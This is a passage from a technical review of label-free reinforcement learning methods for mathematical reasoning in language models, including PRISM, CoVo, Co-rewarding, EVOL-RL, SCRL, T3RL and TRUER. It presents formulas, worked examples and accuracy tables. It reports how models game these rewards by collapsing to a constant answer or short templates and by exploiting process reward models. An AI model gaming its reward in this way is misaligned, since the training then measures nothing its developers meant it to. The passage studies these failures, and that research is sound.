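Before training, correct responses had slightly lower self-certainty than incorrect ones more often than not. As in the earlier test of Intuitor, these comparisons mix responses to different problems.

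PRISM uses GenPRM-7B, which writes out its own reasoning before judging each paragraph of a solution. The score for a paragraph is the probability that GenPRM-7B gives to "Yes" as its verdict. PRISM takes the lowest paragraph score $s_{\min}$ and a verdict on the whole solution $c$, and combines them as

$$r=\frac{2\,s_{\min}\,c}{s_{\min}+c}.$$

If three paragraphs score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 and the whole solution scores 0.8, the reward is 0.32. The average paragraph score, 0.68, would have hidden the bad step. However, the reward is still one number for the whole response, so the update also weakens the two good paragraphs.

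The process reward model wasn't enough on its own. When Ghimire and colleagues used it as the only reward, its scores kept rising, but measured accuracy rose and then fell suddenly because the language model had stopped putting its answers in a box. Ye and colleagues saw faster failures with three other process reward models. Accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 30 to 40 updates.

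Self-certainty training, by contrast, had quickly taught the model to box its answers, so PRISM adds it back. The two rewards have separate advantages, which PRISM combines as

$$A_i=\gamma A_i^{\text{certainty}}+A_i^{\text{process}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ can determine whether training discourages or reinforces a confident mistake. If a wrong response has a certainty advantage of +1.5 and a process advantage of -1.2, its total advantage is -0.45 with $\gamma=0.5$ but +0.3 with $\gamma=1$.

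The table gives accuracy in percent at the last checkpoint, after six passes. The 3B model was trained on MATH and the 7B model on DAPO.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| | Gold | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |
| | Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| | Process reward model | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| | PRISM | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
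| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| | Gold | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| | Self-certainty | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| | Process reward model | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| | PRISM | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

PRISM beat self-certainty by an average of 34 points, mostly because the 3B model collapsed when trained with self-certainty alone. With the 7B model, PRISM's largest lead was on GSM8K. Formatting may explain part of that lead, because even the 7B model trained on gold labels scored 67.9% there, less than the 3B model.

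If self-certainty mainly keeps the answers in the box, a simple format reward might work just as well. Ghimire and colleagues decided against one because someone would have to write it for each task, and their main results don't include the comparison. PRISM also depends on an outside model with its own training, so it isn't a purely internal reward. In the 3B runs, this outside model was larger than the one it supervised. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM can't be better than its process reward model, GenPRM-7B. If GenPRM-7B misses a kind of error, training can reinforce that error.

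### Checking whether the steps point to one answer

CoVo, the method from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, scores intermediate steps without an outside model. It collects all the different final answers in a group of rollouts. At each step of a solution, it then calculates how probable each of these answers would be if the model had to answer at that point. Two quantities summarise the results:

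- *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable one.
- *Volatility* is the position of the last step at which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the number of steps.

The table shows three invented solutions with five checks each. The first check comes before any reasoning, so a solution gets credit if it ends in the answer the model favoured from the question alone.

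| Solution | Most probable answer at each check | Consistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, after a false start | Other, other, own, own, own | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Goes back and forth | Own, other, own, other, own | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misreads the problem, then reasons consistently | Own, own, own, own, own | 1.0 | 0 |

The third solution has perfect scores although its answer is wrong. CoVo can't detect an error when every step supports the wrong answer. It also gives the correct solution a lower consistency score because that solution works through another answer before ruling it out.

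In responses to MATH and MMLU questions, correct solutions tended to settle on their final answer sooner than incorrect ones. This pattern is therefore useful on average, but it has the same weakness as agreement between rollouts.

To calculate the reward, CoVo groups the solutions by final answer and turns each into an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds up the arrows in each group and divides the length of the sum by the number of solutions in the group. The reward doesn't always fall as volatility rises, although the paper says it does. Raising every solution's volatility by the same amount turns all the arrows by the same angle, which leaves the reward unchanged. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, however high the volatility is. The formula therefore penalises differences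 in volatility within a group more than volatility itself.

This calculation gives all solutions with the same final answer the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which steps the optimiser should strengthen. A separate curiosity bonus favours less probable steps to keep the rollouts varied.

CoVo's accuracy was close to that of gold-label training and TTRL. The table shows results on MATH-500 for two of the models, in percent.

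| Model | Untrained | Gold, GRPO | TTRL | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |

CoVo's lead over TTRL is one problem out of 500 on the Llama model and two on the Qwen model. These results don't show that checking the steps is better than voting on the final answers.

### Confident errors at critical tokens

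Chen and colleagues studied confidence at *critical tokens* during training with a verifier that rewarded correct final answers. They called a token critical if its entropy was in the top 10% for its response and its log-probability had changed by at least 0.3 since the start of training. Once training was under way, 4% to 9% of all tokens were critical.

Average entropy at critical tokens started at about 1.6 in both correct and incorrect rollouts. It then fell faster in the incorrect ones and ended up lower, so the model became more confident at these tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened even though the verifier gave incorrect rollouts no reward. An internal reward for confidence would add a direct incentive to lower entropy.

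The comparison may be biased because the model solves more of the easy problems as training goes on, so the incorrect rollouts increasingly come from hard ones. Some of the difference could reflect this change rather than growing confidence on the same problems.

Chen and colleagues' method, ISPO, adds two internal signals to the verifier's reward. One measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the final answer compared with answering straight away. The reward rises with this quantity if the answer is correct and falls with it if the answer is wrong. The other rewards confidence at critical tokens in correct responses. In incorrect responses, it rewards entropy, with an extra penalty when entropy falls below 0.3.

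On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO averaged 55.4% over five mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO, although the GRPO figure comes from another paper. When Chen and colleagues treated critical tokens the same way in correct and incorrect responses, the average fell to 48.0%, so much of the gain depended on knowing which answers were correct. If a majority vote replaced the verifier, a wrong vote would reverse both signals, and the model would be rewarded more for being certain in responses that give the wrong majority answer and for being uncertain in correct ones.

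## Adding a second signal or a few outside checks

A second signal can correct a wrong vote only if it is usually right on the problems where the vote is wrong. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of problems and a checker rejects 80% of all wrong answers. If the checker's mistakes don't depend on how popular an answer is, training still rewards a wrong majority answer on only 6% of problems. But if the checker misreads problems the same way the model does, it may accept most of the wrong majority answers, and adding it changes little.

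Some researchers get the second signal from the model itself, for example by rephrasing the question or rewarding varied solutions. Others use outside evidence, such as the output of a program or a small set of gold labels.

### Labels from a rephrased question

The first version of *Co-rewarding* takes its second signal from a different wording of the problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question without changing the mathematics, and the model in training answers each wording eight times. The majority answer to each wording then becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

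Take the problem whose gold label is 15, and suppose that only the original wording invites the misreading that leads to 12.

| Version | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Label from its own vote | Label from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Rephrased | 2 | 6 | 15 | 12 |

The exchange corrects one label and spoils the other, so the number of wrong labels stays the same. Under plain voting, training moves the responses to each version further towards that version's majority answer. After the exchange, it moves them towards the other version's majority answer, and the two effects roughly cancel until the versions agree. If the majority answer to both versions is 12, the exchange has no effect and training reinforces the error as usual. Rephrasing can therefore help with mistakes caused by wording, but not with those caused by missing knowledge.

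A control run suggests that exchanging the labels adds little on easy problems. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 89.8% of GSM8K after training on MATH with plain voting. Training on both wordings, with a separate vote for each, raised this to 93.5%, and exchanging the labels raised it to 93.7%. On MATH-500, the three scores were 79.8%, 80.2% and 81.2%.

The method was stable on MATH but still collapsed on about 14,000 DAPO problems. *Co-rewarding* suggests that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways.

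### A slowly changing teacher

The second version takes its pseudo-labels from a *teacher*, another copy of the model whose parameters follow the trained model's with a delay. After each update, the teacher changes to

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}},$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the model's own eight rollouts.

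If the schedule covers 300 updates, the starting model still makes up about 22% of the final teacher, and the last 100 updates replace less than a tenth of the teacher. The labels therefore fall between SRT's ordinary votes, which change with every update, and the untrained model's fixed votes, which Shafayat and colleagues found more stable.

The teacher mostly makes the same errors as the model, only later. If the model starts to answer 1 to everything, it gains nothing until the teacher's votes shift too. But a mistake that the starting model makes consistently affects the teacher's labels from the first update. Letting the teacher change was still better than freezing it. On DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 80.6% on MATH-500 with a changing teacher and 78.0% with a frozen one.

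A third version combines the two ideas, with the teacher voting on both wordings. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500 after training on DAPO.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Rephrasing | Slow teacher | Both | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

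The slow teacher beat plain voting by 2 to 7 points. It matched gold-label training on the Llama model but was about 6 points behind it on the Qwen models.

On GSM8K, it beat gold-label training with Qwen3-8B-Base, 94.0% to 87.2%. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the model's GSM8K score must depend heavily on the form of its answers. Before training, the model solved 72.4% of MATH-500 but only 27.8% of GSM8K, which is much easier.

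Plain voting collapsed in these experiments, and the collapse resembled the one Ye and colleagues recorded. In one response, the model correctly calculated that $109+33=142$ but then answered 0.

### Rewarding varied solutions

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote but try to stop it from eliminating alternative answers. They report that after TTRL on AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 16.7% of the problems whether it had one attempt or sixteen. It solved the same five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25, so no later vote could correct its answers to those.

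Their method, EVOL-RL, rewards a response for differing from the rest of its group. It represents each solution as a vector and measures similarity by the cosine. For rollout $i$, let $\bar s_i$ be its average similarity to the rollouts on its own side of the vote, majority or minority, and let $m_i$ be its similarity to the closest rollout in the whole group. Its novelty is

$$u_i=1-\tfrac12(\bar s_i+m_i).$$

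The method rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote. With $\tilde u_i$ for the rescaled value, the rewards are

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{for the majority answer,}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{for any other answer,}\\ -1 & \text{without a readable answer.}\end{cases}$$

Every majority response therefore gets a higher reward than every minority response. If five rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and novelty is evenly spread among the rollouts giving each answer, the advantages range from +0.42 to +1.08 for the majority and from -1.58 to -0.92 for the minority. Plain voting gives each majority response +0.77 and each minority response -1.29. Training still makes the correct answer, 15, less likely, but it penalizes unusual solutions that reach 15 less than familiar ones.

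Unlike plain voting, EVOL-RL also keeps updating the model when all the answers in a group agree, because it still gives higher rewards to more novel solutions. The rescaling makes even tiny differences in novelty produce full-sized updates.

Two other changes support variety. One is a bonus for high entropy in the next-token distributions. The bonus in Ding's theory instead rewards variety in the answers to *different* problems. The other change is a higher upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens in well-rewarded responses gain more probability per update.

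The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy in percent. For sixteen attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Training questions | Method | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, sixteen | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| MATH | TTRL | 12.1 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 28.6 |
| | EVOL-RL | 20.7 | 47.6 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
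| AIME 2024 | TTRL | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| | EVOL-RL | 20.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| | EVOL-RL without novelty | 17.7 | 35.6 | 15.9 | 37.4 |

When the model trained on AIME 2024, most of the improvement over TTRL remained without the novelty reward, so it must have come largely from the clipping and the entropy bonus. Novelty mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500, where removing the novelty reward lowered the sixteen-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%.

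The same changes also helped when training used gold labels, raising ordinary GRPO's single-attempt accuracy by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 points on AIME 2025. Part of EVOL-RL's lead over TTRL therefore probably comes from a general improvement in training.

A response's novelty doesn't indicate whether it is correct, so rewarding novelty can't overturn a wrong majority vote. It can only keep the right answer among the rollouts for a later vote. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took the MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was wrong and measured the share with at least one correct rollout. Between updates 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The comparison isn't exact because the two runs had wrong majorities on different sets of problems by then, but the changes are in the direction expected from the method.

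Their theorem shows that a small reward for variety makes the best policy use every kind of correct solution, assuming that the reward accurately identifies correct solutions. If a pseudo-label replaces the gold label, then by the same argument the best policy uses every kind of solution that reaches the pseudo-label, even if that label is wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the later votes will be right.

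### Combining agreement with self-certainty

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines two internal rewards that fail in different ways. One is the share of rollouts that give the same answer, as in EMPO, plus a small bonus for a readable answer. The other is self-certainty. Like PRISM, the method normalises the two rewards separately, so the one with larger values can't dominate.

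They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with each reward alone and with both:

| Reward | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer share | Fell from 71.8% to 0% between updates 120 and 140, with longer responses |
| Self-certainty | Down to 22.4% by update 160, with responses of about 100 tokens |
| Both | Fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260 |
| Both, with an extra penalty | Still at 88.9% of its peak at update 340 |

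Combining the rewards delayed the collapse because each one penalises a way of exploiting the other. Rambling text around a popular answer lowers self-certainty, and a short template with inconsistent answers lowers agreement. But both rewards are high when the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time. Once all the answers in a group match, the answer share no longer affects the advantage, which then depends only on self-certainty. This may be why the combined run ended in short templates, as runs with self-certainty alone do.

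The extra penalty, called KL-Cov, applies to the 2% of tokens that do most to reduce entropy. KL-Cov selects them by multiplying how far a token's log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. A large product usually means that the update would make an already likely token even likelier. The penalty discourages any change in that token's probability.

At update 160, the full method was 6.6 points behind gold-label training on GSM8K and 3.6 behind on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-3B, the differences were 4.2 and 2.0 points. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration once and claim only that the method resists collapse.

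### Withholding the reward when agreement is weak

GRPO gives each rollout that matches the pseudo-label more weight when fewer rollouts match it. If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts match, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 1.73 when two of eight rollouts match and 0.58 when six do.

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) present SCRL, which rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. This is stricter than PC-Dr.DPO, which only reduces the update when the vote is weak. SCRL also penalises answers that have both less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average entropy. On a hard problem, the model can then learn which answers to avoid even when SCRL rewards none.

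The penalties were essential. With Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025, SCRL reached 8.4%, compared with 2.6% for TTRL. Without the penalties, SCRL reached only 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 votes per problem, SCRL beat TTRL by an average of 7.7 points on five tests. Most of this gain came from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then broke down, while SCRL reached 41.6%. On the other four tests, the average gain was 2.8 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did worse than TTRL on Minerva. Yan and colleagues think this model's answers were so scattered that SCRL seldom found one to reward. They attribute the scatter partly to equivalent answers being counted as different.

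These rules don't detect when the most common answer is wrong. In the example with five votes for 12 and three for 15, the wrong answer, 12, has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 25 points, so it passes both tests and earns the reward.

### Self-verification on Countdown

He and colleagues tested having the model check its own answers, a signal more likely to make different errors. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

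Countdown answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 8 and 25, the target is 90, and every number must be used once. There are $4!\times5\times4^3=7{,}680$ ways to order the numbers, place the brackets and choose among the four operations. Some are equivalent, but the set to search is still large. To check $25\times3+7+8$, the model only has to confirm that it uses each number once and then calculate 75, 82 and 90. An expression that comes to 88 is wrong no matter how many rollouts propose it. Most mathematics problems aren't this easy to check, because checking a final answer such as 15 often means solving the problem again.

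Reward accuracy dipped during training and then recovered, whereas it kept falling in the majority-voting runs on DAPO. The recovery suggests that the model's mistakes in checking were not simply the ones it made in solving. The result also depended on the prompt and on whether the model was instruction-tuned, which makes sense if some models judge whether an expression looks plausible instead of doing the arithmetic. A short script could check Countdown answers without error, so the experiment is useful mainly as a test of the principle.

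### Checking votes by running code

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, move part of the check outside the model. Their method, T3RL, changes how TTRL counts its votes:

1. A second language model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. If the output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout gets several votes instead of one. Five votes worked best.

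Suppose again that five rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15. If two of the rollouts that answer 15 pass and all the others fail, 15 gets $2\times5+1=11$ votes and beats 12, which gets five.

The program follows the rollout's reasoning, so it catches calculation errors but can easily miss a misreading of the problem. If a rollout sets up the wrong equation and solves it correctly, the program returns the same wrong answer and the rollout passes.

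The checks were still quite unreliable. For three models in training, correct answers passed 41% to 59% of the time, and the published accuracy and precision imply that wrong ones passed about 16% to 24% of the time. Most answers were wrong to begin with, so fewer than 40% of the answers that passed were correct. The check is informative, since a correct answer is more than twice as likely to pass as a wrong one, but its unreliability explains why extra votes worked better than discarding every rollout that failed.

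| Model | AIME 2024, TTRL | AIME 2024, T3RL | MATH-500, TTRL | MATH-500, T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |

T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test, but the gain on AIME was only one or two problems. The first model reached 18.3% on AIME with the second model's judgement and no code execution, so about half of its gain there came from that judgement alone. These comparisons don't include gold-label training, so they don't show how much of the gap with it remains.

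T3RL needs no labels but checks every rollout. With 64 rollouts per problem, 80 passes over AIME 2024 take 153,600 checks. But 16 rollouts per problem were enough for T3RL to score 20.0%, and it used 60% fewer tokens, counting those for the checks, than TTRL did with 64.

The largest gain was on a logic puzzle in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%. Here the second model translated the puzzle into logical constraints for Z3, a program that solves them. If the translation is right, Z3 can find the answer by itself, so this experiment comes close to training on gold labels.

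### Learning from a few labels when to reject a majority

In TRUER, Shen and colleagues use a small labelled set to train a checker, which they call a *rectifier*, on cases where popularity and correctness don't match. The rectifier is a language model that reads a problem and one solution, then rates the solution from 0 to 9. Training rewards it for rating correct solutions high and wrong ones low.

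For one of the rectifiers, the labelled problems produced 3,648 solutions. Only 593 were either popular but wrong or correct but unpopular, and Shen and colleagues weighted those 593 to make up three quarters of the total. If all solutions counted equally, a checker could do well by learning to approve whatever is popular.

After this training, the rectifier stays fixed while the main model learns from unlabelled problems. If the rectifier rates the most popular answer at 5 or higher, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the rectifier rates the second most popular answer against the same threshold. If neither answer passes, every rollout gets a reward of 0. In the example, if the rectifier gave the answer 12 a rating of 2 and the answer 15 a rating of 8, the pseudo-label would be 15.

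Training reduced the share of wrong answers that the rectifier accepted from 52.1% to 18.4% on one set of responses. In a run on MATH-500, using the rectifier resulted in 3,365 wrong rewards, compared with 5,100 for majority voting on the same 92,160 responses. Rewards for incorrect responses fell by 73%, but more correct responses went unrewarded.

The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent. The AMC figures are averages of three runs and the others are from single runs.

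| Model and test | Labelled problems | TTRL | TRUER | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 130 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 30 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

TRUER closed about half of the gap to gold-label training on AMC and all of it on AIME. The rectifier in these runs had 4 billion parameters, so for the two Qwen3 models, it was more than twice as large as the model it supervised. With a rectifier the same size as the main model, TRUER scored 57.1% on AMC and 21.5% on AIME. With an untrained rectifier of that size, it scored 19.0% on AIME, slightly worse than plain voting, so the labels seem to matter.

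The labelled problems were closely related to the test problems. They came from AMC 2024 for the AMC 2023 test and from AIME 2025 for the AIME 2024 test. Another result gives some evidence of transfer to a less similar test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a rectifier trained only on MATH problems raised reward accuracy on AMC 2023 from 61.5% to 89.5%, although both sets are competition mathematics with short final answers.

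### Mixing gold labels with votes

A simpler way to use a few labels is to include the labelled problems in training. *TraPO* (2025) gives labelled problems gold rewards and unlabelled ones rewards based on agreement. It also compares how the two kinds of problem develop during training to decide which votes to trust. It reports results close to full supervision using 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (2026) uses labelled problems to learn how the model's internal features differ between correct and incorrect rollouts, then uses those features to judge the votes on other problems. It reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels, which would be surprising unless the method also improves training in some other way.

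Both headline results are for a single number of labels, so they don't show how accuracy changes with that number, or how few labels are enough to prevent collapse. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many labels a different procedure can save. The procedure trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to filter the model's solutions, and fine-tunes on those that remain, without reinforcement learning. The results were comparable to those from 10 to 15 times as many labels.

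The choice of which problems to label probably also matters. Labels would be most valuable for problems where the majority answer is confident but wrong, but the votes can't identify these problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects problems to label during training instead of starting with a fixed set. Shen and colleagues point out that this selection relies on features of the model being trained, which may share the model's biases.

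Even with gold labels on 10% of the problems, a model has an incentive to give a constant answer, because always answering 1 still earns the full reward on the other 90%. The labels can counter the drift towards a constant answer only while some rollouts for the labelled problems are still correct. Once every rollout ends in 1, all the rollouts for nearly every labelled problem earn 0, so the labels have no effect.

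### Which repairs still reward a constant answer

A stable run is better evidence if plain voting fails under the same conditions. The table shows whether it did for each run, and whether a model could still earn the reward by answering 1 to every problem.

| Repair | Length of run | Did plain voting break down? | Reward for always answering 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | About 300 updates on DAPO | Yes, and so did this method | Full |
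| Slow teacher | About 300 updates on DAPO | Yes | Full once the teacher does the same |
| EVOL-RL | At least 105 updates on MATH-500 | No, but its answers became less varied | At least 0.5 out of 1 |
| Two rewards with KL-Cov | 340 updates on MATH | Yes, using answer shares | Full for agreement |
| SCRL | 10 passes over Minerva | Yes, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Full |
| T3RL | 10 to 80 passes over a test | No, on the mathematics tests | Full |
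| TRUER | 90 to 240 updates | No | None if the rectifier rejects it |

The slow teacher, the two-reward method and SCRL each outlasted plain voting, which suggests that they delay collapse. The evidence doesn't show that they prevent it, because none of them removes the incentive that causes it. The runs with EVOL-RL, T3RL and TRUER show better accuracy or variety but barely test for collapse.

T3RL uses outside evidence but keeps the incentive for rollouts to agree. A rollout that fails the check still gets one vote, so if every rollout answers 1, that answer wins even if it fails every check. TRUER can reject every answer and give no reward. Its protection depends on the rectifier, which stays fixed while the model changes and could become easier to fool. Ye and colleagues saw models exploit process reward models within 40 updates. TRUER limits this risk by accepting only one of the two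 most popular answers, but its runs were too short to show whether that is enough. The largest covered 3,700 problems, counting repeats, while SRT's accuracy on DAPO kept rising until at least 6,400.
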